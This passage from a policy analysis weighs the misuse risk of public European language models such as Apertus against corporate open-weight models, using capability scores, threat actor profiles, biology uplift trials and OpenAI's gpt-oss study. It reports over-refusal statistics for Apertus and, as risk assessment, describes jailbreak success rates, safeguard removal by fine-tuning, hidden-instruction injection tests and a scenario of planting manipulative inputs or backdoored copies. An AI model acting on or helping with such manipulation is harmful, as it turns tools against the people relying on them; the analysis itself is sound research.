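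The scores themselves are uncertain by more than that. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the range, the lag is again over eight months. At the top, Kimi would have been ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest model OpenAI was selling that day, so there would have been no lag behind OpenAI. The real uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, because errors in the scale are likely to shift several models' scores in the same direction, but "four months" is still only a rough figure.

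Indices can also disagree about the trend. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, recalculated the lag with Epoch's index because the Intelligence Index seemed too crude, and got a noticeably different curve. Averages over many models are more reliable than the lag of any one. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete, which is close to Epoch's figure.

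### Where Apertus, Prelude and Amália stand

None of the three European public models is among the eleven in the table, so the evidence comes from their developers and from organisations that have used them.

The most evidence is available for Apertus. Companies had already published models of about the same size, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, when its first version came out in September 2025. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, written a year after the launch, reports that in the Apertus team's own benchmarks the original 70B model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. In their peer-reviewed paper, the developers, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, say that on multilingual benchmarks Apertus approaches the best fully open models and rivals or surpasses open-weight ones.

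Federico Magnolfi leads language work at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus for clients. He estimates that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Two years earlier, the best American model was GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scores about 126 on Epoch's scale. The downloadable Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scores about 146. Taken literally, Magnolfi's estimate would put Apertus some 20 points behind a corporate open model of its own time, well over twice the average gap between open and closed models. The estimate is one practitioner's impression, but Artificialy likes the model and has no obvious reason to understate its performance.

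A lack of computing power does not seem to explain the gap. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token, which for Apertus gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a far stronger model from January 2026. The Swiss team therefore used about as much computation as Moonshot, so the difference in performance must come mostly from how each developer used it.

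Training data may explain part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open developers cannot use some data and that this lowers performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy similarly says that proprietary developers often use licensed or undisclosed datasets. Architecture probably matters too. Apertus uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it can be much larger for the same amount of computation.

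Apertus 1.5 is better, but there is less hard evidence about it, because Swiss AI left the benchmark results for the later technical report. The update was also modest in scale: by the token counts in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, it lengthened training by 27% for the small model and 13% for the large one. Early users report progress in some areas and continuing weakness in others:

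| Kind of task | Version | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics, reasoning | 1.0 (70B) | Well behind open-weight models of similar size, on the team's own benchmarks |
| Agent tasks | 1.5 | Much improved, but below other open-weight models, according to Artificialy |
| Following instructions, declining to guess | 1.5 | Better than 1.0, according to the Zurich agency Liip |
| Keeping answers to the sources supplied | 1.5 | Behind commercial models, according to Liip |

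Agent tasks require a model to carry out several steps on its own, such as comparing flights and booking one. They matter for safety because a model that can do them can also automate more of an attack.

Liip's findings come from a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes a test on 7 August against GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but warns against comparing the two directly. Luna is also closed, so the result has limited bearing on premise 1. Josef Kruckenberg, who heads Liip's work on generative AI, adds that some errors came from the software around the model. For example, he attributes an outdated population figure for Zurich partly to the search system that chose the source.

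Prelude is harder to place because it is only a base model. OpenEuroLLM publishes Prelude's benchmark results next to those of comparable models and keeps a public tracker of further evaluations. But tests for base models mostly measure how well they continue or choose between texts, so the results can't be used to place Prelude on the Intelligence Index, where models have to complete long tasks with software tools. By the same rule of thumb, Prelude's training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the figure for Apertus. With so much less training and no fine-tuning, Prelude is unlikely to come near Kimi or DeepSeek on such tasks.

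No published score puts Amália on the same scale as these models. The best indication of its standing is that its developers preferred Gemma 3 when they needed Portuguese fine-tuning data. Amália also inherits the general ability of EuroLLM-9B. *EuroLLM-22B (2026)* reports only that a larger model from that family is competitive with models of similar size in reasoning, following instructions and translation.

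### Models that run on the same hardware

A public model that is competitive with corporate open models of the same size could still matter to people like the lone fraudster in the invented example, whose computer cannot run the largest models.

Memory is usually the main limit. In a compressed format that stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, a model needs about half a gigabyte per billion parameters, plus some working space:

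| Model | Parameters | Approximate memory at four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB |
| Amália, Prelude | 9 billion | 5 GB |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB |

Few individuals own a machine with 1,400 GB of fast memory. Mozilla found that the best model that needs only one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index in September, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. For someone with ordinary equipment, the alternatives to a public model are therefore much weaker than the ranking suggests.

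Corporate models leave no such opening for the 70B version of Apertus. Qwen3.8 27B needs less than half the memory, so anyone who can run the large Apertus can run Qwen instead. The same was probably true when Apertus came out. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year (listed on its *Open-weight models* page). If Magnolfi's estimate of two years is about right, the best corporate model for a gaming computer was already a year ahead of the largest Apertus.

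Companies are also making large models easier to run at home. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, an expensive desktop computer that a small criminal group could still afford. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Inkling 2 Mini, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, a score of 20, the same as Qwen3.8 27B. It also noted how few active parameters Inkling 2 Mini needs to reach that score.

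Premise 1 is most doubtful for computers that can only hold models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, such as old laptops. Companies publish models of that size too, but the claims for EuroLLM-22B and Apertus suggest that public models can come close to corporate ones of equal size on some multilingual tests, so the premise may be false for some tasks. However, models this small are likely to be weak at the most dangerous work, since even Qwen3.8 27B, which is about three times their size, scores less than half as much as Kimi.

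### State-backed models from South Korea and Abu Dhabi

Apertus, Prelude and Amália easily fit the premise that public models trail the best corporate open models, because none of their developers tried to match the leading companies. South Korea is a harder case because its government supports national models built by companies, including LG and SK Telecom, that have industrial experience and large budgets of their own. A conference talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* named South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as notable makers of models after the United States and China.

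Even so, the Korean models trail the best corporate open model on general ability. None of the four open-weight models that Artificial Analysis scores highest is Korean, so any Korean model it has scored must have 31 points or fewer, at least 15 below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

"Trailing" could still be a poor description of such a model, because a score in the high twenties would beat Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open and be only a few points behind DeepSeek. For a group that cannot run a model as large as Kimi, the corporate lead would be those few points, a much less comfortable margin than 15. Companies build these models with only partial public support, so whether they count as public also depends on how much of the money and computing came from the state.

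K2 Horizon is a clearer example because it has a score. Its developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, belongs to a university founded by the Abu Dhabi government, so K2 Horizon is a public model if the university's money counts as public. It scores 18 points, level with Reflection's Beam 1.0, which has a third more parameters, and ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Public models therefore do not trail corporate open models as a class. K2 Horizon does trail the best corporate open models, including Kimi by 28 points, and it scores slightly below Qwen3.8 27B, which needs a fourteenth of the memory.

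### Why a general score cannot cover every harmful task

The Intelligence Index is an average over four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The gap between K2 Horizon and Kimi is so large that K2 Horizon is unlikely to lead in any category. If Kimi scored 46 in all four, K2 Horizon could beat it by 10 points in one and still average 18 only by scoring about 5 in each of the others. Abilities also tend to rise together, so a public model far behind on coding and science is unlikely to lead on harmful tasks that depend on them.

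The average is much less informative about narrow tasks, because developers can deliberately strengthen or weaken a model at these. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* highlights advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company also says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The best open model overall may therefore not be the best for breaking into computers. When Epoch AI ranked models on cyber tasks in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the leading open model was GLM-5.3, which trails Kimi by 14 points on the general index. Mistral Large 4, which is weaker still overall, had its best result on a cyber test.

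The lag in months also differs by task. Epoch found that open models trail closed ones by 4 months overall, but by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months at reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures compare corporate open models with closed ones, so they do not test premise 1 directly.

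The index omits some abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a primarily text-based suite in English, and the firm tests multilingual performance separately. The Swiss team invested most heavily in languages and claims to rival or surpass corporate models there, so a low place on the index would not show that Apertus trails in writing Romansh.

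## What malicious groups and rival states could gain

The defence's second premise is that anyone who could misuse a public model can get and run a stronger corporate one at similar cost. Criminal groups and governments can do so for almost any purpose. The premise is weaker for a lone person with an old laptop, because the corporate models that fit on it are not much better than the public ones.

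Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker they are worried about before they test a model. The taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Four types of actor cover most of the range:

| Actor | What they could run instead of a public model | What might still favour a public model |
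|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individual | A small corporate model on a laptop, or Qwen3.8 27B on a gaming computer | Similar or better quality at the smallest sizes |
| Organised criminal group | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 on a server | Small languages |
| State with little computing power | Kimi K3.1 Pro on two large servers | Distrust of American and Chinese suppliers |
| State with its own AI industry | Its own models, and all of the above | Published training know-how |

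### The unskilled individual

Someone without technical skills can run a small model at home with free software. The small version of Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B need about the same amount of memory, so they cost about the same to run.

A public model that doesn't refuse requests could be more attractive. Prelude doesn't refuse, but it is a base model, so a beginner would find it hard to use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A beginner can therefore already find a model that never refuses and can also hold a conversation.

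Apertus 1.5 does refuse harmful requests, but it often refuses harmless ones too. The Apertus 1.5 technical report (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) found that the small model refused 81.5% of a set of difficult prompts and the large one 67.6%, though many of these prompts only resemble harmful ones. The models refuse much less reliably when somebody tries to trick them. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the small model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of those that used tricks written by people.

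The same report compares Apertus with corporate models of similar size:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Correct answers about hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The small Apertus model, as released, is far easier to trick than Qwen. That could matter to a beginner who does not know that modified models exist, but anyone who knows enough to look for Apertus has probably come across them.

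The last column is a bigger problem for the defence. It shows scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The small Apertus beats Qwen by almost 8 points, so on this test premise 1 fails against the only corporate model of its size in the comparison. The lead may be partly an artefact, because Xu and colleagues scored the models on the probability they assigned to each answer, which may disadvantage a model that does best when it reasons first. WMDP also mostly measures recall, and a person who can recall or look up the right facts may still be unable to use them.

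The other possible attractions are weak. A permissive licence makes no difference to someone planning a crime. A trusted public name offers no extra secrecy, since a conversation with any model run on a person's own laptop stays on that laptop.

### How much models help novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on what a novice can do with a model's help comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic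 sequence.

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on this outcome.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
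- When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models did harm, to 2.62.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

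These results contrast sharply with the models' test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to reflections by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). A high score on a biology test, whether from a public or a corporate model, is therefore weak evidence of how far a novice would get in a laboratory with its help.

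One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A later analysis shows that bad advice was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the correct pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The hands-on work was therefore less of an obstacle than the original figures implied.

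Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience gives much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

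Language models already help novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold effect.

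The trial supports a defence of public models that does not need premise 2. If the best models of summer 2025 gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, the first version of Apertus, which was well behind them, would probably have given less. The newer findings suggest that the gap between strong and weak models is growing, because good advice seems to have been one of the things novices lacked. If so, a novice in 2026 would have more reason to prefer the strongest model available.

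People with training may gain more. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's closed model Claude for worrying biology research and the company blocked them. They chose a model whose provider could watch them, which suggests that they valued quality or convenience over privacy. But they may not be typical, since a scientist who used downloaded weights would leave no record for a company to find.

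Like most studies of uplift, the laboratory trial and the computer-based trial both used internet access as their baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study, with 527 teams of non-experts and an unreleased frontier model, that used the same baseline. None of the three compares a new open model with older ones.

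### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The clearest measurement of marginal risk before an open release is the study OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the larger gpt-oss model's capabilities with those of existing models and examines how much more dangerous an attacker could make it after release.

OpenAI researchers simulated a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing power but cannot train a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then trained one copy further for biology and another for hacking. They compared the biology version with three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

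| Biology test | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' own unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the open rivals |
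| Four outside tests by SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser |

SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late. The specially trained gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model, but on most tests its lead was small or uncertain. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on practical knowledge and lower on the other in-house tests.

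The researchers compared the hacking version only with o3, not with any open-weight rival, and gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Extra training barely improved the results on professional-level hacking puzzles, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. These results show that gpt-oss was weak at hacking by the standards of 2025, but the tests did not measure what it added for somebody who already had DeepSeek or Qwen.

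OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier". This finding contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

The biology comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss because, unlike gpt-oss, the three competing models got no adversarial training and mostly no extra tools such as a web browser. Nobody knows how large the overstatement is, since some models may respond better to further training than others.

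The fairest comparison in the study avoids most of this problem because it tested gpt-oss as OpenAI planned to release it, without a browser. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. On troubleshooting, however, even this version of gpt-oss was significantly better than the other models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but it published enough detail about the comparison's weaknesses for outsiders to judge it.

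### Tests of Apertus and other public models

No public model appears to have had a test as thorough as OpenAI's. Among the three European models, Apertus seems to have come closest. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS recognised before the first release that they could not rely on refusals in a model that anyone can modify, so they tested whether a version that did not refuse had dangerous knowledge. It produced fragments of instructions for improvised weapons, which included some worrying ingredients and might convince a layperson. It had fairly detailed general military knowledge compared with other open-weight models, but offered no usefully detailed tactics.

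The tests before version 1.5 were broader, and in some of them the testers compared Apertus with other open models:

| Danger | Point of comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised chemical, radiological and explosive weapons | Information on the web | Realistic-looking recipes, but not enough for somebody to make a weapon at home and nothing beyond the web |
| Hacking | Common open-weight models | Limited usefulness, and "significantly below" the others |
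| Help with sexual abuse, especially of children | Modified models of the same size | No more compliant than models already available |

Xu and colleagues ran the first and third tests, including on versions without refusals. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking, and also found that Apertus could not format its output consistently enough to automate attacks. According to the technical report, the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability, which is the same reasoning as premise 1.

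The results on hacking and sexual abuse are direct evidence of low marginal risk because they compare Apertus with what people could download instead. The weapons test is less informative. The team left out biological and nuclear weapons because it thought a home attacker would lack the equipment for biological weapons and the components for nuclear ones, and it considered such tests more important for frontier models. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government centre for protection against such weapons, received early access to Apertus, but the report's account of the tests gives no findings from the laboratory. Public evidence is therefore most limited for biology, the area OpenAI examined most closely and the one where a single successful attack could do the most damage.

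Outsiders also cannot repeat the manual tests, because Xu and colleagues withheld the criteria, which could help an attacker, and provide the full review only on request. They also did not retrain Apertus to make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's study assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, a sum comparable to Amália's entire initial funding, so a small public project could hardly afford to copy it in full. Such a project could still test its model and the best corporate ones on the same biology questions, which would cost far less and resolve much of the uncertainty about premise 1.

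Even a full test would have limits. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A comparison with other models is somewhat easier to interpret, because a test that misses an ability in one model may miss it in the others too. But the comparison would not reveal an unusual strength that nobody thought to test.

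### Organised criminal groups

Criminals already use language models. Bengio and colleagues describe the misuse of AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though data on its scale is poor. Organised groups can buy or rent the equipment to run a model and hire people who know how to modify it.

The large Apertus model needs little hardware for its size. A Swiss company that tested version 1.5 compressed the 70B model enough to fit on a single 96-gigabyte processor and still handle long documents. By rough memory estimates for four-bit compression, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs at least three such processors, GLM-5.3 at least four, and Kimi K3.1 Pro about fifteen.

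A criminal group with one processor could run Qwen3.8 27B instead of Apertus, and a group with several could run DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model uses only 16 billion parameters for each token, compared with 70 billion for Apertus, so it needs roughly a quarter of the computation. For a fraud operation that sends millions of messages, the savings could soon make up for the cost of the extra memory. Such a group therefore has little reason to choose the large Apertus on hardware grounds alone.

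Hackers have a clearer reason to choose other open models over Apertus. GLM-5.3 led the open models on cyber tasks in October 2026, while Apertus scored significantly below common open models in Orange Cyberdefense's test. Xu and colleagues also report that Apertus 1.5 cannot use software tools in its reasoning mode, and that they did not design its training for agent tasks. Attackers who wanted a model to plan and carry out an intrusion would need both.

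Refusals and licences give a malicious group little reason to prefer a public model. A competent group can obtain or make a version of a corporate model that does not refuse, and a licence that permits commercial use will not affect its choice. If it rents a model from an online provider, it gives up some secrecy whichever model it picks. A public model would be the better tool mainly for text in a language that corporate models handle badly.

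Criminals could also exploit a public model's trusted name by tampering with the model and republishing it as a convenient version for schools or town halls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that the long chains of modification and redistribution behind open-weight models make it easier for one person to introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. People already repackage Amália and Apertus for legitimate reasons, so a tampered copy would not look unusual.

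This danger is hypothetical and also applies to corporate models. But the capability comparison does not account for it, because the criminals would exploit people's trust in the model rather than its abilities. A public developer can reduce the risk by publishing official compressed versions and a way to check that a copy is genuine.

### States with little computing power

A government without its own AI developers can run the strongest open models. Two servers with eight 96-gigabyte processors each would have enough memory for a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls on chips may raise the price or force the government to buy through intermediaries, but sixteen processors are a small order compared with the thousands that developers use for training.

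Adapting a model is also affordable. The two rounds of fine-tuning for Amália took about 5,600 processor-hours, which would cost roughly 17,000 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour. The same work on Qwen3.8 27B, which has three times as many parameters, would cost about 50,000 dollars. A ministry that can afford the first can almost certainly afford the second, so the lower cost of a small public model would rarely determine which model it chose.

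The most serious concern about such states is that a model might help their weapons programmes. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in the spring, so corporate models of similar general ability have probably been downloadable since the summer. These may still be weaker than Opus 4.6 at the relevant science, but even then a state would be more likely to get help from Kimi or DeepSeek than from Apertus.

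A government might still choose a public model for political reasons. Officials who distrust both American and Chinese companies might prefer one from Switzerland or the European Union, particularly if they can inspect its training data. A clear licence also matters more to a government than to a criminal, because ministries have lawyers and procurement rules. These advantages matter most for ordinary administration, such as translating documents or answering citizens' letters.

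A government that adopts a public model could use it for surveillance or propaganda. The model adds no capability if the government would otherwise have used a better corporate one, but it adds some if rules or suspicion had kept the government from using any foreign model. Such cases are probably rare, since a security service willing to spy on citizens is unlikely to reject Qwen because its training data is undocumented. Separately, the best corporate models might still perform poorly in the languages of the people under surveillance.

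### States with their own AI industry

The best-known military use of a foreign open model is a Chinese tool called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted it from Llama 2 13B. Their June 2024 paper described a system for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

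The case shows that a licence can do little to prevent military use. Meta's terms prohibited it, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but Meta had no way to take the weights back. Apertus's usage policy has a similar weakness, because a state agency could accept it under any name or get a copy of the model from somebody else.

It is much less clear that China gained anything important. ChatBIT was a small experimental system based on a model that was already out of date, and Reuters could not establish whether the military ever put it into service. The researchers also had domestic alternatives. Alibaba had published a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters in September 2023, nine months before their paper. They could probably have built something similar if Meta had never released Llama 2.

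Yet they chose Llama. Its reputation and the many existing tools for working with it may have mattered more to them than its country of origin or exact test scores. A well-documented public model could attract researchers for the same reasons. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if people continue to misuse public models, because it concerns what they could use instead. If a military researcher picks Apertus when an equally good or better model is easy to download, the release has influenced the choice of tool without adding much to what the researcher can do.

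Since 2024, China has also become the source of most of the leading open-weight models, and European public projects borrow from them. Chinese agencies have little reason to use Apertus for general reasoning, coding or hacking when they can obtain better models at home.

There are still three ways in which such a state might benefit from a trailing foreign model:

- The model may be better at a particular task, such as understanding a language that the state's own developers have neglected.
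- Its published data, code and training logs may contain know-how that the state's developers lack, even if the finished model is of no use to them.
- The state can study the model in order to attack the people who rely on it.

The last possibility does not depend on how capable the model is. A foreign intelligence service that has the weights can run Apertus on its own machines and, without alerting anyone, test as many inputs as it likes to find ones that make the model mistranslate or ignore its instructions. It could then hide such an input in a document it expects the Canton of Ticino to translate with Apertus.

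Xu and colleagues on the Apertus team looked for weaknesses of this kind by hiding instructions in images, including white text on a white background, and did not see version 1.5 follow them. But human-written tricks succeeded against the small model in almost a third of attempts on HarmBench. That benchmark measures whether a user can get harmful answers out of the model, so the result doesn't show that a document could make the model act against its user. It does suggest that a patient attacker would find ways to manipulate it.

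Whether this counts as marginal risk depends on what Ticino would have used otherwise. An attacker could study Qwen or Llama in the same way, so replacing one of them with Apertus doesn't expose the canton to a new type of attack. With a closed model, the attacker wouldn't have the weights, but the canton would have to send its documents to a company's servers. Public offices can reduce the danger by keeping the model away from systems where a bad output would do damage and by having people check important translations.

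On present evidence, a state with a strong AI industry gains almost nothing from the general abilities of a model like Apertus. Any real gain would come from special skills, training know-how or the opportunity to study a system that another government uses. A gain from general abilities was more plausible with Llama when American open models were ahead, and it could become plausible again for a state whose own companies fell behind or stopped publishing weights.

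### The American rule on exporting model weights

The United States briefly adopted a rule that relied on similar reasoning. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of some of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It made exceptions for certain companies based in allied countries.

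The rule exempted published weights. The bureau reasoned that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at that time. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, however much computation its developer had used. If a foreign government could already download a better model, controlling the weaker one would have burdened American companies without withholding much from that government.

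This second exemption resembles premise 2, with the strongest open model as the baseline. Apertus would have passed easily. By the usual rule of thumb, training Apertus 1.5 70B took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Its weights are also public, and stronger open models exist.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. It did not reject the comparison with open models, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the government found this reasoning unsound.

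The rule gives only limited support to the defence of public models, however, because it compared models by overall power rather than task by task. That may have been enough for its purpose of keeping advanced general capabilities from rival states.

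## Small-language ability as a benefit and as a possible source of risk

The defence's fourth premise is that public models have advantages in niches such as small languages, and that these advantages are mostly harmless. In published tests, public models write Romansh, Estonian and Latvian better than the corporate open models they were compared with, but Google's open models do better in Finnish and European Portuguese. The advantage in Romansh is unlikely to cause much harm, partly because the language has only 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, but the small number of speakers also limits how many people can benefit.

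### How developers build language coverage

To learn a language, a model first needs text in it. Non-English text made up about 40% of the training data for the first version of Apertus, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, and 20% for Prelude, from OpenEuroLLM. Swissinfo cites estimates of around 10% for current models in general.

A large share of the training data can still leave very little for each language. Apertus's 40% is roughly 6 trillion tokens spread across some 1,800 languages, an average of about 3.3 billion each. Prelude's 20% is 2 trillion tokens spread across about 35 languages, an average of almost 60 billion each. The actual amounts vary enormously, since there is far more German than Romansh on the web.

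The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes (tokens), also matters. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) counted the tokens in English sentences and their translations into Southeast Asian languages. With the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an English-only model, the Indonesian sentences took 2.2 billion tokens and their English counterparts 1.9 billion. The Burmese sentences took 1.2 billion and their English counterparts 0.2 billion. A model with this tokenizer needs about six times as many steps to write a sentence in Burmese as in English, and can fit much less Burmese into its context window. OpenEuroLLM avoided some of this problem by training its own tokenizer for European languages.

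Finally, developers need tests in the language. Romansh had no broad translation test until Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues hired native speakers to translate an existing test set for *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025). They needed six versions: one for each of the five regional written varieties, whose speakers only partly understand each other, and one for Rumantsch Grischun, a constructed standard that authorities use for official publications.

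The number of languages in the training text is a poor measure of competence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated Apertus 1.5 in its less common languages, and that its examples of reasoning and following instructions cover only a few dozen languages. When they tested translation of English news into Cyrillic Serbian, the small Apertus model's score fell from 54.9 in the first version to 8.2 in version 1.5. They used ChrF, which compares short sequences of letters in a translation with those in a human one and gives a score from 0 to 100. Version 1.5 still scores 58.0 in Croatian, a closely related language that uses Latin letters, so it is probably writing Serbian in Latin letters too.

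### Results against corporate open models

The same report compares the small Apertus 1.5 with two of Google's Gemma models, a small Mistral model and EuroLLM 22B, another public model, which its developers trained on a European public supercomputer. These are ChrF scores for news translated from German into Romansh and from English into the other languages:

| Target language | Apertus 1.5 8B | EuroLLM 22B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
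|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh (Rumantsch Grischun) | 65.7 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 43.9 | 35.1 |
| Romansh (Sursilvan) | 62.2 | 31.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 | 32.7 |
| Estonian | 55.8 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Latvian | 54.8 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| European Portuguese | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Finnish | 61.8 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 56.8 |
| Swahili (Tanzania) | 47.5 | 9.8 | 61.8 | 57.9 | 31.7 |

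Apertus leads by a wide margin in Romansh, including the four regional varieties not shown, where it beats Gemma 4 by 13 to 21 points. Human ratings support this result. Bilingual raters, recruited from the team and its members' professional contacts, scored translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model produced them. In Sursilvan, the most widely spoken variety, Apertus 1.5 averaged 77.1, while EuroLLM averaged 3.5 and Ministral averaged 0. The raters did not score Gemma.

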